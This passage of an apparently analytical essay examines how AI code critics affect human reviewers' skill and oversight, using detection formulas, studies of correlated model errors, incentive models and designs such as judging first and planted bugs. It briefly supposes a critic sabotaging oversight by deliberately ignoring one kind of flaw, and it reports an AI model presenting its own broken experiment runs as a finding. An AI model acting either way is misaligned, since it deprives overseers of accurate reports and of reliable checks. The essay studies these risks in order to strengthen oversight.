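| Exposure: minutes → years | Yes | Unknown | Almost none |
| Stakes: none → pay and liability | Somewhat | Unclear | Small bonuses had little effect; nobody has tested liability |
| Mastery: possible → perhaps never possible | Yes, where there is little skill to lose | Yes, because people have nothing to fall back on | People near chance before they had help |

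## When a loss of human skill would make oversight worse

According to the calculator comparison, a reviewer's loss of skill doesn't make oversight worse as long as her AI critic stays available. Whether this is true depends on how many flaws the critic misses, and on whether the missed flaws are spread evenly or concentrated in particular kinds of work.

### Two ways to catch a flaw

When a reviewer works with a critic, either the critic flags a flaw and she accepts the flag, or the critic misses the flaw and she finds it herself. Three probabilities describe this:

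- *c* is the chance that the critic flags a real flaw.
- *a* is the chance that the reviewer accepts a correct flag.
- *u* is the chance that she finds a flaw the critic has not flagged.

The share of flaws that the two detect together is *D* = *c*·*a* + (1 − *c*)·*u*.

In an invented example, a reviewer working alone finds 60% of flaws. She is then given a critic that flags 80% of all flaws, and she accepts 95% of its correct flags. She finds only 40% of the flaws it misses, perhaps because they are harder or because she reads less closely now that she has the critic. Together they detect 84% of flaws (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84). After some years with the critic, she finds only 10% of the flaws it misses.

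| Share of flaws detected | When *u* = 0.4 | When *u* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary flaws (*c* = 0.8) | 84% | 78% |
| A kind of flaw the critic rarely flags (*c* = 0.1) | 45.5% | 18.5% |

For ordinary flaws, the calculator comparison works well. The reviewer has lost three quarters of her ability to find what the critic misses, but the pair still detects far more than she once did alone. A slightly better critic, with *c* = 0.87, would bring the pair's detection rate back to 84%, which is plausible given how fast critics are improving.

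The loss of skill does more harm with the other kind of flaw. Any fall in *u* lowers *D* by that amount multiplied by (1 − *c*), so the same loss of skill reduces *D* by 6 percentage points in the first row and 27 in the second. If 10 of every 100 flaws are of the second kind, the pair now detects about 72 of the 100, up from 60 when she worked alone. But it detects only about 2 of those 10, whereas she would once have found 6, assuming they were no harder for her than the rest. A company that tracked only the total would conclude that its oversight had improved.

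A value of 0.4 for *u* is realistic, since it is close to the share of missed defects that Dissanayake's participants fixed and the share of missed cancers that the British breast-screening specialists detected. The specialists did much better on the same cancers without AI, so *u* can be low even when nobody has lost any skill. A reviewer who can no longer find a flaw and one who has stopped looking have the same effect in the formula.

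### When most warnings are false

The formula counts only detected flaws, so a reviewer could score perfectly on *a* by accepting everything the critic flags. Whether she can afford to do that depends on how many flags are false alarms. Suppose that 1% of an AI's outputs are flawed, and that the critic flags 80% of the flawed outputs and 5% of the sound ones. Among 10,000 outputs, the numbers are:

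| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are right, or about 14%. A reviewer who accepts them all rejects 495 sound outputs, while one who dismisses them all is right 86% of the time but misses 80 flaws. To do better than either, a reviewer has to know enough about the work to tell which flags are right.

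With a good critic, losing this skill would reduce detection more than losing the skill of finding flaws. If *a* fell by 30 percentage points, the pair's detection rate for ordinary flaws would fall by 24 points, compared with 6 if *u* fell by the same amount. Reviewers who use a critic do at least keep practising the skill that *a* measures.

False alarms make up a larger share of a critic's flags as the AI under review improves. If only 0.1% of outputs were flawed and the critic stayed the same, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. Some critics' flags may be right far more often. Anthropic's engineers rarely dispute the findings of the company's AI code reviewer, and flaws in code are probably much more common than one change in a hundred. The calculation applies better to a search for something rare and serious, such as an AI agent sabotaging its task.

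### Paying people to look

The 9,425 outputs without a flag contain 20 flaws, about one in every 470. A reviewer who reads them carefully will find nothing wrong with nearly all of them, and her employer may struggle to give her a reason to keep reading. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research on this problem by Gérard Cachon and Hamsa Bastani, who also worked on the chess and mathematics trials. In what they call the "human-AI contracting paradox", an employer has to pay more for careful checking as an AI's errors become rarer.

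The paradox arises because the employer can see whether an output turned out to be right, but not how carefully the reviewer checked it. In another invented example, a careful check catches 80% of the AI's errors and takes effort that the reviewer values at $2. The employer pays her for each correct output. If the AI errs on one output in ten, careful checking raises her chance of payment by 8 percentage points, so it is worth her effort only if the payment is at least $25 (0.08 × $25 = $2). If the AI errs once in a hundred outputs, the payment must be at least $250, and at one in a thousand, at least $2,500. The employer also pays this amount for every output that would have been correct without her.

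Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy, random spot checks or comparisons with other workers, might slow this growth but cannot stop it as long as pay depends only on accuracy. Spot checks don't stop it because the AI is nearly always right on the checked items too, so a reviewer who did nothing would usually pass.

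A critic makes this worse for the outputs it does not flag. In the example with 10,000 outputs, 1% of all outputs are flawed, but only about 0.2% of the unflagged ones are. If pay has to grow with 1/*p*, getting people to check the unflagged outputs carefully would cost almost five times as much.

Wharton expects some companies to respond by delaying use of advanced AI, and others by relying on the AI entirely and accepting occasional failures. Some may even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Oversight takes less effort when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, since people can then concentrate on its weak points. For example, a reviewer who knows where *c* is low can focus her own reading there.

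These results come from a model in which workers care only about money and effort and know exactly how often the AI errs. Many reviewers also care about being right. Yin and colleagues also assume that payments can't be negative, which rules out fines, but a clinician who misses something can be sued. The threat of a large loss might keep people checking at a lower cost, though it might also drive them out of the job.

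The contracting paradox is about effort, but a reviewer who has no reason to look for problems also gets no practice at finding them. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models people who choose how much effort to put into work that an AI helps with. When their skill changes with how they work, instead of staying fixed, more help from AI can lower productivity. In the invented example, the critic left the company better off on average even after the reviewer's skill had declined, but the model shows that this result isn't guaranteed.

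### When the critic makes the same mistakes

A critic's blind spots do most harm when the AI it checks shares them, as with critic B in the earlier example.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, or from mistakes in the answer key. But more accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that *c* may not rise as fast as a critic's general ability.

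Using a critic from another company may do little to avoid shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for other similarities, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the study's first set of questions, and 7 points more often on the second. They also found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that AI judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one.

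Adding more critics has limited value for the same reason. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges on 1,000 items with known labels. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is equivalent to roughly *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. With *k* = 9 and *r* = 0.39, that is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/*r*, or about 2.6, independent votes.

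A second critic can leave the reviewer with many more flaws to catch if it tends to miss the same ones as the first. In the invented example, the critic missed 20 flaws in 100. A second critic of the same quality would cut that to 4 if its errors were independent of the first one's, but only to about 10 if their errors had a correlation of 0.39. Both critics would have passed the remaining flaws, and a reviewer might take their agreement as a good reason not to look.

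Even a different type of AI judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, grade work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The cause could be shared training, criteria that left conventions unstated, or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference grades. The data could not show which, so some of the apparent errors may be matters of opinion.

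An AI critic may also overrate work written by the same model. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own output and could increase it.

Even the strongest models make mistakes that a reviewer might have to find alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an earlier round of tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models'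 abilities. A critic that might make the same mistake could confirm the arithmetic and raise no objection. To catch the error, a person would have to wonder why so many answers were missing, and people probably learn to do that by running experiments that go wrong.

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and grading, not from critics that review code. A model can also catch some of its own mistakes, as OpenAI's early critic and the copies of Claude that reviewed the Bun translation did. So shared errors lower *c* for some kinds of flaw, but they don't make AI critics useless.

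### If AI judges better than people

Supporters of the calculator comparison have a stronger reply, that AI may soon judge work so well that human skill adds nothing. In the invented example, the critic alone already flags 80% of ordinary flaws, while the pair detects 78% after the reviewer's decline. For every 100 such flaws, she wrongly dismisses 4 correct flags and finds only 2 flaws the critic missed. The company would detect more flaws by acting on every flag, but it would also reject many sound outputs.

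A reviewer increases the number of flaws detected only if the flaws she finds that the critic missed outnumber the correct flags she dismisses, which requires (1 − *c*)·*u* > *c*·(1 − *a*). With *c* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.95, *u* must be above 0.2. If *c* rises to 0.95, *u* must be above 0.95, which hardly any reviewer could achieve. A better critic can therefore make a reviewer redundant for detecting flaws even if she loses no skill.

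This kind of handover has already begun on a small scale. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as AI reaches the required standard. Jain and colleagues accept that if AI alone consistently does better than people working with AI, there will be little reason to keep people in most decisions.

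They still see a role for human judgement, partly because people are by definition more accurate than AI about their own preferences. This is a good reason to keep asking people what they want, but it gives little reason to keep them in practice at finding bugs, because a person can say what a program should do, or help write the rules an AI rater applies, without being able to read the code.

Measuring how good the AI is does require skill. All the calculations above require somebody to know *c* separately for different kinds of flaw, and AI judges are poor at estimating it. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. A company can check some work without relying on anyone's judgement, by running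 the program or having a computer check the proof. For other work, it needs reference answers from experts, which Jain and colleagues expect to become harder to collect as AI improves.

In the extreme case, a critic might sabotage oversight by deliberately ignoring one kind of flaw. Then *c* would be zero for that kind and *D* would equal *u*, but the critic's average record could still look excellent. People can also sabotage reviews, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, but institutions have long experience guarding against that.

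For both measurement and protection against sabotage, a company could keep a few experts in practice, rather than every reviewer, and have them inspect a sample of the outputs that its critic did not flag. The less skilled these experts were, the larger the sample would have to be. If about one in 470 unflagged outputs had a flaw, experts who find 40% of such flaws would have to read about 3,500 outputs for a 95% chance of finding even one, while experts who find 10% would have to read about 14,000.

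## Ways of using AI critics that may preserve human judgement

According to the design argument, a well-designed AI critic need not weaken anyone's judgement. One design shows the reviewer evidence without a verdict, which helped Jain's less practised raters. Most of the others make the reviewer think before she sees the critic's comments, or make the comments harder to get. Researchers have tested some of these designs on people making decisions with AI advice, but measured only their accuracy while they had the advice. The trials that tested people without AI afterwards used learners. So it is still unknown whether any of these designs preserves an overseer's skill.

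### Judging before seeing the critique

A reviewer could read the code and write down her own findings before seeing the critic's list. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI suggested an answer with reasons, but it overlooked the key ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. The rest used one of three other designs, in which they had to decide first and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. These three designs had similar results, so the table combines them.

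| | Right ingredient picked out, all meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Decide first, wait or ask | 57% | 27% |

The three designs prevented some over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy was no better than when the suggestion appeared immediately. The averages imply that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, cancelling most of the gain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise describes the designs as reducing reliance on both correct and incorrect suggestions.

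Reviewers might also resist such a design. The more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. With such a design, only people who enjoy effortful thinking became significantly better at getting both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions along with the X-ray, and eight recorded their own conclusions before seeing the AI's. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its conclusions from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. Where the reference diagnoses were most reliable, radiologists who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate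 when it was right (94% against 96%). The study was too small to establish differences of this size. Judging first did not take noticeably longer, perhaps because the other group spent more time considering the AI's conclusions.

Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer made little use of it. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, about 5% of those the AI disagreed with. The AI was right more often than they were overall (94% against 90%), so it must have been right in roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreements. That estimate depends on reference diagnoses about which experts often disagreed.

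Similar stubbornness toward an AI critic could lead reviewers to miss flaws. Judging first should raise *u*, the reviewer's chance of finding a flaw that the critic misses, but it may lower *a*, her chance of accepting a correct flag. If the critic flags 80% of flaws, losing one percentage point from *a* cancels out a gain of four points in *u*. Code reviewers may be less stubborn than radiologists, because they can often run the code to check whether the critic is right.

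Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's may not help in every setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three broadly similar measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures were particularly ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

A measure can also make people defer less to AI without improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The presentation changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. When people overruled the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. If a critic is usually right, a company should therefore check that having reviewers judge first improves their decisions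 rather than just making them more sceptical.

The best reason to expect judging first to preserve skill comes from the chess trial, in which students improved more if they had to choose a move before seeing the best one. But those students were still learning, and none of the experiments on judging first tested how people performed without AI afterwards.

### Asking reviewers questions

A critic could also ask the reviewer questions before she gives her verdict. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers had planted errors in three of the tasks. One group first answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan. A second considered how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did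 neither.

People who were asked about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who were asked "what if" questions, so Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions. But neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no questions, which is the comparison that matters to a company deciding whether to add questions. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so reviewers' opinions may be a poor guide to which questions work.

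By contrast, a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that questions about assumptions cut the odds of a correct verdict by more than half compared with no questions. It also found that people did better on faulty drafts than on sound ones, the opposite of the raw results. Accidentally swapping the codes for right and wrong verdicts in the adjusted analysis would explain both reversals, but that is a guess. Until someone resolves the conflict, this experiment is weak evidence for or against asking questions.

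### Measures tested only on learners

Prompts to reflect can take time away from practice. In *Benefit or Bottleneck?*, a randomised experiment at Carnegie Mellon, adults practised Python with personalised feedback from an AI. Half of them also had to compare their answer with the corrected code and explain what had gone wrong. This doubled the time they spent on feedback and reduced their practice by 40%. They did no better on any measure, and at the end of the session they did worse than people who had simply kept practising.

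The time limit probably matters. Carnegie Mellon University's *Reflection Prompts Can Slow Down Learning, CMU Study Shows* reports that everyone had eight minutes, so each minute of reflection replaced a minute of practice. A reviewer with limited hours and a long queue faces a similar trade-off. Reflection might help someone more if they have plenty of time, or if they already know the basics and need to understand one difficult mistake.

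Another approach is to make help slower or more expensive. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment reduced over-reliance, but the experiment did not measure skill afterwards. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of charging for help on later skill. In the study, 124 people worked on puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. During a 20-minute practice period, two of three groups could pay an AI to reveal the position of one object, chosen at random. Each request cost about 1.5 cents of a person's bonus in one group and 2.7 cents in the other. Everyone then worked on more puzzles without AI.

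| | Requests per person | Time per puzzle afterwards, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 92 seconds |
| Dearer help | 3.3 | 87 seconds |
| Cheaper help | 6.7 | 112 seconds |

All three groups were about equally accurate afterwards, but people offered the cheaper help were slower. The researchers assigned the prices at random, so this is reasonable evidence that easy access to help can slow learning. It is less clear that people were slower because they asked for help more often. The difference in requests could easily be due to chance, and 33 of the 82 people with access to the AI never used it.

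How often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved slightly more, though this may be because they were more determined to begin with. If working alone was the cause, making people wait for help might protect skill better than charging them for it, since they would have to spend time on the problem first. Charging could also weaken oversight, because a reviewer who skips the critic to save money may approve a bug that it would have caught.

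A more ambitious design would have an assistant watch the reviewer work and step in only when she needs help. Current models may be bad at this. *AI Assistants Overassist* tested four models as teachers of a student simulated by an AI model. The teachers received the student's reasoning a few words at a time and could interrupt once. They interrupted in 90% of cases, typically before a fifth of the reasoning had appeared. Telling them to interrupt only if truly necessary made little difference.

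Fifty people also acted as teachers, but only on brain teasers. They interrupted less often than the models (in 74% of cases, compared with 94%) and much later. About 59% of the models' messages gave away all or nearly all of the solution, compared with 35% of the people's.

The models interrupted less often when they were given the student's whole attempt and told whether the answer was right. With this information, they interrupted in 54% of cases, and almost never when the student had succeeded. A critic could similarly wait until a reviewer had finished, but it would not have the correct verdict to compare with hers. Because the student was simulated, the experiment shows how the models behave but not how their help affects human skill.

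### Practising without the critic

Pilots have to fly without the autopilot regularly. According to the World Economic Forum article, employers should organise similar practice for people who work with AI, instead of leaving it to each worker. The studies of pilots give this some support. They also suggest what to practise, since Casner's pilots had more trouble with the mental work than with controlling the plane. For code reviewers, the equivalent of that mental work is probably figuring out what unfamiliar code does and why it fails, rather than remembering how to write it.

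No study has assigned some overseers to regular unaided practice and others to none. The study of Polish clinics comes closest, because the doctors there worked without the polyp detector on some days. If deskilling caused the drop in their unaided detection, those days were not enough to prevent it.

Reviewers who practise without a critic on real work may miss flaws it would have caught. In the earlier invented example, a reviewer found 60% of flaws alone and 84% with a critic. If she worked without it one day in ten, she would find about 82% on average. A company could avoid that loss by running the critic on those days after she had recorded her verdict. She would then also find out what she had missed, which overseers seldom do. Judging first on only this sample of the work would take less time than doing so on every change. The company could also use her recorded verdicts to measure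 her unaided skill.

### Planted errors

Airports test their security staff by adding images of weapons and other threats to the X-rays of real bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. The screener presses a button when she suspects a threat, and the system notifies her straight away if it was artificial. It also notifies her if she misses one. A software company could similarly plant bugs in code and keep them off the AI critic's list of bugs.

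Planted errors measure performance and also make errors less rare, which reduced misses in the field experiment by Epping and colleagues. This evidence is better than the evidence for most of the other measures because it comes from detection in real work. But the experiment involved sorting images and did not test whether anyone's skill lasted longer. More frequent targets can also lead to more false alarms.

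Measuring one reviewer's skill this way takes many planted errors. Suppose a reviewer gets one planted bug a week and catches 40% of them. After 50 weeks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so even a substantial loss of skill could go unnoticed. Pooling 20 such reviewers would reduce the margin to about 3 points. Somebody also has to write realistic bugs and make sure none reach customers. OpenAI's contractors planted convincing bugs when they tested CriticGPT, so writing them is at least feasible.

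When a reviewer misses a planted bug, she may have lost the skill to recognise it, or she may not have looked because the critic had reported nothing. To tell these apart, a company would also have to test her on similar bugs with the critic switched off.

Researchers have already used planted errors on professionals. Sánchez explains that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were correct, to make the supposed AI look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The experiment measured over-reliance but did not try to reduce it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends that clinicians train with deliberately wrong AI advice and assess patients themselves before consulting the AI. Both suggestions are sensible, but clinicians might become alert in a simulation and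 relax again on the ward.

### What AI companies do

A staff survey that Anthropic published in December 2025 suggests that its engineers spend a lot of time overseeing AI. By their own estimates, they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work to it, so they presumably had to supervise much of the rest. Anthropic reports that some worried about losing the deeper skills needed to both write and critique code.

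In the interviews, a security engineer described a solution from Claude that was clever "in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might propose. The engineer thought only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Another engineer compared using Claude to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Some interviewees said junior colleagues asked them questions less often, which may remove another way of learning to judge code.

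These are impressions from August 2025, when Claude models were much less capable. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, staff estimated things such as the share of their work that involved AI. Neither the survey nor the interviews tested how well anyone could find bugs alone. People can misjudge such things, and Anthropic itself cites research in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up.

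No AI developer appears to have published a routine for measuring its reviewers' unaided skill. Companies do publish figures on how engineers react to a critic's findings, but these do not measure that skill. Outside researchers have not measured this either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still lists the effects of AI-written code on reviewers' automation bias, fatigue and skill, especially among junior and mid-level reviewers, as a subject for future studies.

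### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, is partly meant to keep overseers aware of automation bias, but it does not yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but were postponed by an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. An AI critic for ordinary business software would probably fall outside both groups.

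Warnings may help only a little, since they did not stop Skitka's students or Jain's raters from following wrong advice. However, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found in three experiments in a medical setting that warnings can make people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. Warnings take little effort, so they are worth giving, but they cannot replace a skill that a reviewer has lost or never had.

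The World Economic Forum article makes a similar criticism of the law, which can guarantee that a person can intervene but not that she can tell when she should. It proposes that the rules require people to show that they can override the system. Planted errors would be one way to test this, since a reviewer who regularly catches bugs that the critic missed can evidently do more than approve its findings.
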